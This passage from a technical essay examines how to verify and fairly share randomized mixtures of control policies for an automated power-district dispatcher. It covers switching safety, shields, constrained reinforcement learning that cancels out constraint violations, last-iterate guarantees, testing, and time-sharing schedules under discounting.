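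How serious this is depends on which cases the parties want to compare. If the guarantee is that two identical homes receive the same treatment during the same shortage, it concerns a single run and survives the draw. It fails only when someone compares what happened with what would have happened under the other policy. Engineers can repair it by counting the result of the draw as an input, so that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. This will not satisfy a resident who objects to luck deciding her treatment. Her objection would be stronger if copies of the system ran different policies for different homes at the same time.

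Secrets raise a similar problem. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into several shares and must never reveal all of them, even across separate runs. Suppose the secret is a single bit. The first share is a random bit, and the second records whether that bit matches the secret. Each share alone looks like a coin toss, but together they reveal the secret. Policy A publishes only the first share, and policy B publishes only the second.

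Each policy reveals only one of the two shares, so a single draw does not expose the secret. But if the parties hold a new fair draw every year and keep the same shares, both shares will be public after five years with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 94 percent. The agreement should therefore state how many draws the guarantee covers.

A guarantee called *probabilistic noninterference* is more robust. It requires every sequence of public events to have the same probability from any two starting states that look the same to the public, even if their secrets differ. If every component meets this requirement and the draw is independent of the secrets, the lottery meets it too, because it averages the same probabilities with the same weights from either state. The guarantee can fail if the draw depends on the secrets. For example, if the machine used the factories' confidential production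 figures to choose between A and B, the choice could reveal something about those figures.

Clarkson and Schneider also show how to check many of these guarantees. If any violation can be shown with at most k partial runs, engineers can run k copies of the system side by side and check an ordinary safety property of the combined system. For a guarantee that compares two runs, a lottery between policies A and B requires three checks: A with A, A with B, and B with B. Checking each policy separately misses A with B. A lottery among ten policies requires 55 checks, 45 of which pair two different policies.

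### Switching policies during a run

If the system changes policy during a run, even a guarantee that holds on every run of each policy can fail, because the combined run may not be one that either policy could produce alone.

Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle that extends one meter to each side of its path. It will reach the obstacle in ten steps and moves 0.2 meters left or right at each step. If it follows a policy of always moving left or one of always moving right, it passes two meters from the obstacle's center. If it alternates between the two policies at each step, it ends up back at the center and hits the obstacle.

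Choosing at random at every step is almost as bad. The robot clears the obstacle only if at least eight of its ten moves are in the same direction. If it flips a fair coin for each move, it has a 912/1,024 chance (about 89 percent) of making between three and seven moves to the left and crashing, whereas it never crashes if it draws a direction once at the start and sticks with that direction.

A dispatcher can fail in the same way without moving anything. Suppose policy A uses up the battery in the first half of a shortage and cuts supply to the factories in the second, while policy B cuts supply to the homes in the first half and uses the battery in the second. Each policy keeps the hospitals supplied throughout. If the system switches from A to B halfway, the battery is already empty when B is due to use it, and the hospitals may lose power.

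### Proofs that allow switching

Clarkson and Schneider note that engineers can prove a safety property with an *invariance argument*, which shows that the system never leaves a set of safe states. To allow arbitrary switching, the proof needs a single set of states that works for all the policies, known as a *common invariant set*. It must meet three conditions:

1. The set contains the starting state.
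2. The set contains no harmful state.
3. From every state in the set, the next action of every component leads only to states in the set.

The system then stays in the set no matter which policy chooses each action, so it never reaches a harmful state. If a policy has memory, its memory counts as part of the state.

Separate proofs for the components do not provide such a set. The proof for the robot's leftward policy covers only the states that policy reaches, and a move to the right takes the robot outside those states.

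A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant set with a function of the state. The function is zero or negative at the start and positive at every harmful state, and no permitted action can take it from zero or below to a positive value. If the same function meets these conditions for every component, switching between components is safe.

A version of this guarantee also holds for systems with random events. Let V be a function that is never negative, is at least 1 at every harmful state, and never rises in expectation at any step under any component. The probability of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most V's starting value. For example, if V starts at 0.001, the probability of harm is at most 0.1 percent. This is because, if the run stops as soon as it reaches a harmful state, V's expected value at the end is at least the probability of harm and at most V's starting value. The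 bound holds however the system switches between policies, as long as the choice at each step depends only on what has already happened and not on random events still to come.

Switching between policies can also make a system unstable, even when each policy is stable alone. Engineers study this problem in *switched systems*, which change between several rules of motion. Suppose two numbers x and y describe how far a network is from its normal state. One policy changes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and another changes it to (0, 2x). Either policy alone restores (0, 0) within two steps. Alternating between them changes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), so the disturbance doubles at every step.

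Switching cannot destabilize the network if a single measure of the distance from normal shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step under every policy. Such a measure is called a *common Lyapunov function*. A minimum time between switches, or *dwell time*, can also prevent instability. Suppose that k steps after a switch, the disturbance is at most 4 × 0.8ᵏ times its size at the switch. If the system waits at least seven steps before switching again, the disturbance at each switch is at most 84 percent of its size at the previous switch.

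Waiting helps when every policy brings the system back to normal, but it would not help the robot, which crashes if it changes direction once after three to seven steps. A more general rule is to switch only from states where engineers have proved the new policy safe. The dispatcher, for example, could switch only when there is no shortage and the battery is full. Even small probabilities of failure between switches can add up, so the verifier should bound the probability of failure over the whole run.

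### Controllers that leave room for choice

Engineers can also verify a set of permitted actions for each state instead of a single action. A controller that allows any action in the set is called *permissive*, and a policy may choose among those actions, even at random. If the policy proposes a forbidden action, a filter called a *shield* replaces it with a permitted one. The verifier needs to check only that every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action and that all permitted actions keep the system in the safe set.

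For the robot, let d be the difference between the numbers of left and right moves so far, ignoring the sign, and let r be the number of steps left. The robot can still pass the obstacle if d + r is at least 6, because it can use all the remaining steps to move away from the center. A barrier function for the controller is therefore

6 − d − r

The value starts at −4. Each move towards the center raises it by 2, and a move away from the center leaves it unchanged. The controller can permit two moves towards the center but must block a third.

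If the two policies now take turns at every step, the robot moves left, right, left, right and left. The shield then blocks the next move to the right, so the robot keeps moving left and passes the obstacle 1.2 meters from the center. No schedule or sequence of coin tosses can make the robot crash.

This protection changes what the parties have agreed to. In the robot's case, the policy that happened to choose the fifth move determined which side the robot passed on, although both policies had equal turns. A shield over a dispatcher could likewise block one side's preferred actions more often than the other's, even if each policy chose half of the actions. The parties should calculate their utilities for the system with the shield in place, because averaging the utilities of A and B would no longer give the right values.

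## Whether every policy in the mixture must be verified

A lottery meets a limit on the probability of harm if every policy in it does, but it can also meet the limit when some of its policies don't. Suppose the district's agreement allows at most a 1 percent chance of a serious blackout each year. A cautious policy has a 0.4 percent chance and a fast policy has a 1.4 percent chance. A fair draw between them has a 0.9 percent chance overall, which meets the limit, but there is a 50 percent chance that the district gets the fast policy, which breaks it.

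An average can hide far worse policies than this one. If the other component is the cautious policy, the draw can select a policy with harm probability h with any probability up to

(1% − 0.4%) / (h − 0.4%)

An agreement that limits only the average risk of a blackout would allow the district to include a policy that is certain to cause one, provided the chance of drawing that policy was no more than about 0.6 percent.

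### What each promise requires

| Promise | What the parties need to prove |
|---|---|
| Before the draw, the chance of harm is at most 1% | An upper bound for each component, with a weighted average of at most 1% |
| The draw selects a policy above 1% at most one time in 20 | A bound of 1% for components that make up at least 95% of the draw |
| Whichever policy the draw selects, its chance of harm is at most 1% | A bound of 1% for every component |
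| Harm never happens | A proof for every component |

Guaranteeing that a mixture's average risk stays within a limit requires only an upper bound on the risk of each policy, and some of those bounds can exceed the limit. If nobody has analyzed a policy, its bound is 100 percent.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) uses this kind of average when a system faces a new task. It mixes a new policy with a known safe one and raises the new policy's share in steps. The proof that each mixture meets the constraint uses only the constraint values of the two policies. The district could introduce an untried policy the same way. If engineers can show only that the new policy's chance of harm is below 5 percent, they can give it a 13 percent share and the cautious policy the rest. If they later lower the bound to 2 percent, they can raise the new policy's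 share to 37.5 percent.

A proof that bounds the whole mixture's chance of harm also bounds each policy's, because no policy can have a negative chance of harm. For a policy drawn with probability p, the bound is the mixture's bound divided by p. If a fair draw between two policies has at most a 0.9 percent chance of harm, neither policy can exceed 1.8 percent. But with the same bound on the mixture, a policy drawn 1 percent of the time could have a 90 percent chance of harm. A policy's bound is only as good as a separate proof when the mixture's chance of harm is proven to be exactly zero, since every policy that could be drawn must then be harmless.

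### How training produces mixtures

Researchers in *constrained reinforcement learning* know this problem well. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and the constrained version adds limits on quantities such as expected energy use or the expected number of collisions. The standard methods guarantee these limits only for a mixture of policies, not for each policy in it.

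The usual *primal-dual* methods penalize the policy in proportion to the quantity being limited. In each round, they train the policy to increase its reward minus this penalty. They then raise the penalty's weight if the policy exceeded the limit and lower it if the policy stayed below the limit.

Suppose the fast policy earns a reward of 1 and the cautious one earns 0.6. With a penalty of λ per percentage point of harm, their scores are 1 − 1.4λ and 0.6 − 0.4λ, so the fast policy is better when λ is below 0.4 and the cautious one when λ is above 0.4. In this simple version, each round finds the better policy exactly and then changes λ by a tenth of the excess over the 1 percent limit.

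| Round | Price | Better policy | Excess over the limit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | Fast | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.43 | Cautious | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.37 | Fast | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.41 | Cautious | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.35 | Fast | +0.4 |

The penalty weight then returns to 0.39 and the cycle repeats. The deviations from the harm limit sum to zero over the five rounds, so choosing one of the five rounds' policies at random, with equal probability, gives a harm probability of exactly 1 percent. The reward is 0.84, the highest possible for any lottery over the two policies that stays within the limit. But an engineer who stops training after round 5 and installs the latest policy gets the fast one, which breaks the limit. Changing the weight in smaller steps doesn't solve this, because at any weight other than 0.4, either the fast policy or the cautious one scores better than any mixture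 of the two.

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) explicitly returned such a mixture, as a lottery over policies, in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. In a simulated car race, their mixture met limits on braking and distance from the center of the lane. Their algorithm estimated each policy's costs separately and averaged the estimates. They noted that engineers could use the same estimates to pick the best single policy.

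### How violations cancel out

In the five rounds above, the cautious policy's unused allowance offsets the fast policy's violations. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls this *error cancellation*. It distinguishes *weak regret*, which adds up all the excesses, positive and negative, from *strong regret*, which adds up only the positive ones. The five rounds have a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 percentage points.

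The difference matters most when a system learns while it operates. Müller and colleagues note that an algorithm can be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero weak regret, even though driving too carefully one day does not undo a crash the day before. In their simulations of small random problems, the standard algorithm kept violating the limit for as long as they ran it. A higher learning rate made it swing faster, but changing the rate did not make the swings smaller.

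In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) observed the same pattern in a simulated figure that had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. During a single training run, the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, but training looked stable when the researchers averaged several runs.

Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, give an example with a danger zone on each side of a safe region. A mixture that alternates between the left and right zones is always in danger but can look safe on average. This happens if engineers count positions to the left as negative and positions to the right as positive, so that they cancel out, but not if they measure the time spent in either zone. A better measure would not help with the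 fast and cautious policies, because blackouts already count as positive under both.

Some recent guarantees still allow cancellation. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the average excess over all the policies from training, and counts a negative average as zero:

max(0, average of (cost − limit))

This is zero for the five rounds above. If we instead count each negative excess as zero before averaging, the result is 0.24 percentage points.

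### Methods for a single policy

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that a policy sampled from a mixture may violate the constraints significantly. Storing every policy from training also takes a lot of memory. In practice, engineers usually deploy only the last policy and give up the mixture's guarantee. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, also argue that a safety-critical application needs a guarantee for the one policy it will use.

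Researchers therefore look for *last-iterate* guarantees, which say that the final policy comes close to the best possible reward and exceeds no limit by more than a small error ε. Moskovitz and colleagues obtained one by doubling the current gradient (the direction of fastest improvement) and subtracting the previous one at each update. This anticipates the next change, so training moves towards a solution instead of cycling around it. The updates to both the policy and the penalty weights have to use this rule.

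Another remedy is to add a small bonus for varied behavior, so that the policy changes gradually with the price. With a bonus weight of 0.05, the best policy in the example acts like the fast one with probability

1 / (1 + e^((λ − 0.4) / 0.05))

The Lagrange multiplier then settles at about 0.38 and the probability at 60 percent, so the final policy has a 1 percent probability of harm. Müller and colleagues used such a bonus, along with a term that stabilizes the multiplier, to prove the first last-iterate guarantee for a primal-dual method with any number of constraints.

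The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and also makes the policy respond gradually. A later paper, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), returns to the bonus for varied behavior and removes the assumption that runs can start in any state. That assumption would be hard to satisfy for a power network, because engineers would never start one in the middle of a blackout.

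The methods differ in how much computation they need for a small error:

| Method | Policy updates needed, up to constants and slowly growing factors | Increase if the error must be half as large |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues' later method, with one policy update per price change | 1/ε³·⁵ | About 11 times |
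| Lu and colleagues' later method, with many policy updates per price change | 1/ε² | 4 times |

These are upper bounds from proofs under different assumptions, so they are weak evidence about actual running times. Still, the bounds for methods that avoid a mixture have fallen quickly. For systems that learn by acting in an unknown environment, Tran and colleagues reduced the bound from 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶ episodes in the simplest comparable setting. They also extended the guarantee to problems with too many states to list. Their experiment was small and synthetic, but the final policies fluctuated much less with their method.

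A last-iterate guarantee allows an error of ε, so engineers who need to meet a limit exactly should train against a stricter one. They also have to verify the result, because the theorems rest on assumptions that a real training run may not satisfy.

Sengupta and colleagues instead looked for good single policies among those that ordinary training had already produced. In a simulated warehouse, their system decided which containers people and robots should empty, subject to four limits. Policies that met all four limits appeared regularly across 20 repetitions of the training. One of these scored 20.5 on a measure of containers emptied per hour. A policy trained without limits scored 61.8, but it greatly exceeded the capacity of the human workstations.

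They also prove that a modified training method produces at least one policy whose combined score for throughput and violations is close to the best possible. The modification gives no credit for staying below a limit, so violations can no longer cancel out. But a policy with a good combined score can still break a limit, because higher throughput can offset a small violation. Engineers would still have to check the policy they select.

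### When one policy contains the lottery

Every mixture has a single-policy counterpart with the same expected reward and costs, as *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes for the average over training episodes. To build it, engineers calculate how often the mixture visits each state and takes each action there. Suppose the fast policy reaches a peak-load state eight times a year and keeps the load high, while the cautious policy reaches it twice and cuts the load. If each policy is equally likely to be drawn, the mixture averages four visits with high load and one with a cut, so the single policy keeps the load high with probability 4/5 in that state.

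This calculation is practical only when engineers can list the states. Moskovitz and colleagues report that averaging the parameters of neural networks is ineffective.

A single policy of this kind usually randomizes at every step, as do the final policies from the last-iterate methods. If it chooses between fast and cautious behavior every day, and engineers have proved that switching is safe, its risks can average out over the year. But a policy could also toss one coin on the first morning and act like the fast or the cautious policy from then on. Verified as one policy, it has a 0.9 percent chance of harm and passes. After the toss, the chance is 0.4 percent if it acts like the cautious policy and 1.4 percent if it acts like the fast one.

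To prevent this, the parties should say when the limit applies. They could require that, on the day after the draw, the chance of harm be at most 1 percent given every random choice the system has made by then. They could apply the same clause on later dates to also cover random choices the policy makes during the run.

### Comparing the costs

Proving the limit once for the whole mixture may not take much less work than proving it separately for each component, because a proof about the mixture has to cover every run that any component can produce. The number of separate proofs is also manageable, because a lottery needs only a few components. Parties who start with hundreds of policies from a training run can reduce the mixture to a few before they verify anything.

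Separate proofs are more useful when the bargain changes, for example because the factories' fallback improves and the Nash lottery shifts towards policy B. If both policies already had proofs that they met the limit, the parties could change the odds immediately. A proof that covered only the average at the old odds would no longer apply, unless it also listed each policy's chance of harm so that the parties could recalculate the average. In the fast and cautious example, they could then give the fast policy any probability up to 60 percent and still meet the limit.

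A single trained policy needs only one proof and no draw. But if the bargain changes, the policy may need retraining and a new proof, so this approach is more suitable once the parties have settled their terms.

Requiring every component to pass can also exclude a valuable policy. In the example, the best lottery under an average limit earns 0.84, while the cautious policy alone earns 0.6. Parties who consider this too large a loss could ask engineers to add a shield to the fast policy or look for a version whose chance of harm is below 1 percent.

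### Testing the mixture from outside

If the parties have no proofs, they might test the lottery by running it many times and counting failures. This is a poor way to find a rare component that often fails. Suppose the draw selects a component 1 percent of the time, that component fails in 10 percent of its runs, and the others never fail. Each trial of the mixture then has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of showing a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, testers need n trials such that

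(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Suppose a mixture runs a bad policy 1% of the time, and that policy fails in 10% of its trials while the others never fail. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 trials of the mixture, because only about 30 of them run the bad policy. Testing that policy alone requires only 29 trials, the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

The problem is worse when the other components fail occasionally. If they fail in 0.4 percent of their runs, the bad component raises the mixture's failure rate only from 0.4 to about 0.5 percent. Distinguishing these two rates, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, takes roughly 50,000 trials. A log of which policy the draw selected in each run would make it much easier to see that one component fails more often than the others. Better still, the agreement could give testers direct access to each component.

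Testing also requires many trials. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that one component fails in less than 1 percent of its runs, testers need 299 trials without a failure. To reach that conclusion about three components with 95 percent confidence overall, they need 408 trials of each without a failure. Even then, the results apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

### When all the proofs share a mistake

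Separate proofs for several policies usually rely on the same world model, so one mistake in it can invalidate all of them. Suppose the model underestimates the frequency of severe storms, and the true chances of a blackout are twice those in the proofs. The cautious policy then has a 0.8 percent chance of harm, the fast policy has 2.8 percent, and the fair draw averages 1.8 percent. Averaging cannot cancel these errors because the proofs underestimate the risk of both policies.

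Adding more policies to the lottery does not reduce the risk that the selected policy's proof is invalid. If all the proofs share a model, and there is a 2 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that invalidates them, the risk is 2 percent. It would also be 2 percent if each proof had its own model with an independent 2 percent chance of such an error, because the district runs only one policy.

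Independent models become useful if the district discovers that policy A's proof was mistaken and wants to switch to policy B. B's proof would still have only a 2 percent chance of being wrong. With a shared model, the same discovery would also invalidate B's proof, leaving the district with no verified alternative.

Errors in the model can also affect some policies in the mixture more than others. Policy B runs power lines close to capacity more often than policy C, so a mistake about how hot lines behave would matter more for B. Engineers should therefore test the model most carefully in the conditions each policy is likely to create.

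If the modelers supply several world models, a lottery can hedge between them, but only on average. Suppose one policy has a 0.4 percent chance of harm in a first model and 1.4 percent in a second, while another policy has the reverse. A fair draw between the policies has a 0.9 percent chance of harm in both models, so it meets the average limit whichever model is correct. But whichever policy the district draws will break the limit in one of the two models.

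Parties who want a reliable alternative could pay a second team to build its own world model and verify every policy in the mixture against both models. Three policies would then need six proofs instead of three. The second model would add little protection if both teams used the same weather records and those records contained too few storms.

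## Taking turns instead of drawing lots

The fair draw is worth an expected 0.6 to each side, but one side then gets the policy it likes less for the whole run. *Time-sharing* avoids this gamble by having the district follow policy A in some periods and policy B in others, on a schedule both sides know in advance. Suppose each period under A is worth (1, 0.2), each period under B is worth (0.2, 1), and both sides value a run at the average of its periods. Alternating between A and B then gives each side 0.6 in the long run.

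Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, illustrate the difference with a file server that gives a user a 20 percent chance of downloading at 2,000 kB per second and an 80 percent chance of downloading at 20 kB per second. The average of 416 kB per second is a reasonable measure for the server's operator, but a single user cares more about her chance of a fast connection. Similarly, the fair draw gives each side 0.6 on average but never gives both sides 0.6 in the same run, whereas alternation gives both sides 0.6 in every run.

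People may also find a schedule easier to accept than a policy that randomizes at every step. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025), a paper on machine maintenance, notes that such policies may seem unintuitive, untrustworthy or hard to interpret.

### The order of turns

Parties usually prefer to have their turn early. A *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much each period counts relative to the one before. A party that gets u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on values the schedule at

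(1 − δ) × (u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

The factor 1 − δ makes the weights of all the periods add up to 1. With δ = 0.9, alternation that starts with A is worth (1 + 0.9 × 0.2) / 1.9 = 0.621 to the residents and (0.2 + 0.9 × 1) / 1.9 = 0.579 to the factories. Repeating the pair doesn't remove the residents' advantage, because they go first in every pair.

The parties can correct most of this by reversing the order in the second pair and then swapping A and B throughout the next block of four.

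| Repeating schedule | Residents' body | Factory association |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| A B B A | 0.602 | 0.598 |
| A B B A B A A B | 0.6005 | 0.5995 |

Shorter turns also help. A discount factor of 0.9 per year is about 0.991 per month, so simple monthly alternation is worth 0.602 to one party and 0.598 to the other.

### When a schedule can match any lottery

Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proved that N parties with the same discount factor δ can reach every point of the convex hull if δ is at least 1 − 1/N. His parties may randomize their actions within a period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, restate his result for fixed sequences without randomization. If there are m deterministic policies and δ is above 1 − 1/m (1/2 for two policies, 2/3 for three), some sequence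 of them gives every party exactly what a given lottery over them would give in expectation.

Their proof includes a method for building the sequence:

1. Give each policy a target share equal to its probability in the lottery.
2. Give period t the weight (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹, which is how much it counts in the parties' valuations.
3. In each period, run the policy whose accumulated weight is furthest below its target.

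Before period t, the total weight still to allocate is δᵗ⁻¹. At least one of the m policies is short of its target by at least 1/m of that amount. Running such a policy in period t uses up a fraction 1 − δ of the remaining weight, which is less than 1/m if δ is above 1 − 1/m, so the policy never exceeds its target. Since the remaining weight shrinks towards zero, every policy ends up with exactly its share.

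For the fair draw with δ = 0.9, the method begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, B, A. If the sequence continues forever, each side gets exactly 0.6.

Sorin shows with an example that his bound cannot be any lower. In each period, each of N parties names one party in the group. If they all name the same party, it gets 1 and the others get nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. To average 1/N each, they must agree in every period. But if δ is below 1 − 1/N, the first period has more than 1/N of the total weight, so the party named in that period gets more than an equal share.

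The district would have the same problem if δ were 0.4 per year and turns lasted a year. The first year would carry 60 percent of the weight, and the side whose turn came second could get at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is less than it would get under policy C. Monthly turns would raise the discount factor per turn to about 0.93 and make an even split possible again.

A Pareto-optimal lottery for n parties needs at most n policies, however many are available, so a sequence of those policies can match it whenever δ is above 1 − 1/n.

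These results assume that the schedule never ends. Sorin also gives a game in which the parties can split the gains evenly over two periods but not over three. If the district's agreement lasts three years and each turn lasts a year, one side gets two turns and the other gets one. Without discounting, the sides average 0.733 and 0.467. The parties should therefore choose a turn length that divides the agreement into an even number of turns.

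### Scheduling uneven shares

A lottery that picks A with probability 3/4 is equivalent on average to a schedule with A in three periods out of four. The lottery with probabilities 3/8 for A, 3/8 for B and 1/4 for C becomes an eight-year rotation, such as A, B, C, A, B, A, B, C. Without discounting, this rotation has the same averages as the lottery, 0.5875 for each side and 25 hours a year with the lines close to capacity. But the lines still spend 40 hours close to capacity in each year of policy B, so the rotation meets the operator's limit only if the limit applies to an average over several years.

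With discounting, Fudenberg and Maskin's method works for any shares, but it can distribute the turns badly. For shares of 3/4 and 1/4 with δ = 0.9, it runs A for seven periods before it first runs B. The whole agreement is worth 0.8 to the residents and 0.4 to the factories. After those seven periods, though, the residents have received so much of their share that the rest of the schedule is worth only 0.58 to them and 0.62 to the factories. The residents may then want to renegotiate.

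Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by building short cycles, each worth roughly the right amount, and then applying the method to whole cycles. In the district, the cycle A, B, A, A is worth (0.791, 0.409) and the cycle A, A, B, A is worth (0.812, 0.388). The discount factor per cycle is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is above one half, so some sequence of these two cycles is worth exactly (0.8, 0.4). B now runs once in each four-period cycle, and the remaining schedule is always worth between 0.35 and 0.45 to the factories.

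### Parties with different patience

When one party is more patient than another, both can gain by trading early turns for late ones. Suppose the residents' discount factor is 0.9 and the factories' is 0.7. If the district runs B for three periods and A forever after, the schedule is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.783 to the residents and 0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.7³) = 0.726 to the factories. Both do much better than under the fair draw.

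Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, credit this observation to a 1999 paper by Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner, which showed that such trades can reach outcomes beyond the convex hull. But Salonen and Vartiainen find that the exact results of Sorin and of Fudenberg and Maskin no longer hold without a public draw. In their model, one indivisible prize goes to either a patient or an impatient party each period. The best value that one party can get, given what the other gets, jumps at points in every interval, however small. A slight change in what the patient party receives can therefore greatly change the best outcome for the impatient one. Because this makes the best outcome hard to compute, negotiators in this position should settle for a good schedule rather than search for a perfect one.

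Brandl and Mackenzie (2023) show in *Patience ensures fairness* that fair schedules still exist. They call a division of the periods *proportional* if each of n parties thinks its own periods are worth at least 1/n of the total. If each party discounts at a constant rate, a proportional division exists if every party's discount factor is at least 1 − 1/(2n − 2), which is 1/2 for two parties and about 0.94 for ten. Simple rotation doesn't require anyone to report how much they value future periods, but it is only approximately fair.

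Two sufficiently patient parties can use the old method of having one divide and the other choose. Suppose the residents, with a discount factor of 0.9, divide the periods into two schedules that they value equally, one of which might contain the first six periods, the twelfth and a few later ones. The factories, with a discount factor of 0.7, choose this schedule and value it at about 0.91, while the residents get exactly 0.6 from the other. The division is fair by this standard, but the side that chooses gets all the gain from the difference in patience. The parties may therefore prefer to negotiate a trade, such as three periods of B followed by A.

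### Rotation against repeated draws

The district could instead hold a new fair draw in every period. A side's utility in each period is then 1 or 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over 100 independent draws without discounting, the side's average utility has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 / √100 = 0.04. Each side has about a 10 percent chance of winning fewer than 44 draws and being worse off than under policy C. Strict alternation over the same 100 periods gives each side 50 turns, so the standard deviation of its average utility is zero.

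Discounting makes the repeated draws riskier, because a few early results count for a large part of the total. The standard deviation of a side's discounted value is

0.4 × √((1 − δ) / (1 + δ))

For δ = 0.9, this is about 0.09, even if the draws continue forever.

Alternation removes the chance involved in a draw, but the value of a turn still depends on the weather, and a side may have its turn in a mild year, when priority is worth little. A schedule can also coincide with an outside pattern. If turns lasted six months, one side could have priority every winter, while independent draws would not favor either side in this way. An advantage of a known schedule is that a factory can plan its maintenance for the periods when homes go first.

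The parties can check the system's log to see whether it kept to the schedule. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops measures of how close an observed sequence of turns is to ideal alternation, and compares them for groups of two to ten agents.

### Where time-sharing fails

Taking turns works only if the system can return to a state it has left. In an example by Brázdil and colleagues, a system can stay in its first state and earn a reward for one objective, or move permanently to a second state that rewards the other. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between staying and moving gives expected long-run averages of (0.5, 0.5). Every deterministic strategy gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), because a temporary stay in the first state doesn't affect the average over an endless run.

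A single handover can be enough if the parties discount the future. With δ = 0.9, running A for seven periods and B forever after gives them payoffs of (0.617, 0.583). But if policy A required the district to build a substation on the only site that policy B could use, no schedule could give both sides a turn, and only a draw could give them equal chances.

Some policies also need to stay in place for a long time to be worthwhile. Suppose each handover lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.5, half the value of a period under their favorite policy, because factories have to reorganize their shifts and homes their heating. If turns last L periods, each side averages about 0.6 − 0.5/L without discounting, so turns must last more than ten periods to beat policy C. But discounting limits how long turns can be. At δ = 0.9 per period, a first turn of ten periods would carry 65 percent of the total weight,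 which rules out an even split. Turns can last at most six periods if an even split is to remain possible.

Averages can mislead when the value of a sequence depends on the order of events. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose AI systems that reflect different stakeholders' values at different times, but point out that people may care about the whole sequence of events. Someone who wants dessert after the main course isn't satisfied by the same dishes in reverse order. A factory that needs six months of uninterrupted supply to complete an order may get nothing from alternating months, even though it has priority half the time. Negotiators should ask each side to value the complete schedule before adding up the periods.

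Klassen and colleagues also show that the fairness of a schedule depends on whether people evaluate it only at the end, at regular intervals or after every step. Suppose the parties multiply their average utilities to date at each check. The product is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 after the first turn, but 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 after every complete pair of turns. The parties should therefore schedule reviews for the end of a pair, so that neither side complains merely because its turn has not come yet.

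The last danger is that a side refuses to hand over control when its turn ends. Suppose the factories control the system during their turn, the next turn belongs to the residents, and δ = 0.9. Keeping to the alternating schedule is worth 0.579 to the factories from then on. If they refuse to hand over control, they get 1 per period until the residents switch the system off for good, and nothing afterwards. Refusing for k periods is worth 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.570 for eight periods and 0.613 for nine. The threat of a shutdown therefore deters the factories only if the residents can carry it out within eight periods.

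Fudenberg and Maskin use a more forgiving threat. If one party breaks the schedule, the others hold it to a low payoff for a fixed number of periods. Cooperation then resumes on terms that reward those who carried out the punishment, so they have no reason to skip it. Under a technical condition on the available payoffs, sufficiently patient parties can sustain any agreement that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

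How much patience the parties need depends on the agreement. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example in which, however patient the parties are, they can sustain two outcomes but need a public draw to sustain some averages of them. So a schedule that matches a lottery's payoffs may still need outside enforcement.

### Safe handovers

A single draw at the start requires the initial state to be safe for every policy in the lottery. Time-sharing adds a condition at every handover, because switching within a run can cause harm even if each policy is safe on its own. If S(B) is the set of starting states for which engineers have verified policy B, the district may switch from A to B only when

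current state ∈ S(B)

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles this problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. A shield overrides unsafe actions, and each new obstacle may require a new shield. But the current shield might leave the robot in a position that the next one does not cover. The robot therefore keeps its current shield until a new one covers its position. In the meantime, the current shield treats everything outside the robot's view as unsafe, so it can keep the robot within known territory for as long as necessary. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and always has a permitted action.

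The district could follow the same rule and keep running policy A until the system reaches a state in S(B). Engineers must then verify A for the longest possible wait, not just for its scheduled turn. They should also prove that the wait will end. Otherwise, policy A might never charge the battery enough for B to start safely, and the factories would lose their turn without anyone breaking a rule.

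*Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov Chains* (Altman and Shwartz, 1993) proposes schedules that suit this requirement. The system alternates between deterministic policies and switches when it reaches a predetermined state. For the district, that state could again be a full battery and no shortage. The paper shows that some schedule of this kind is optimal for long-run average costs.

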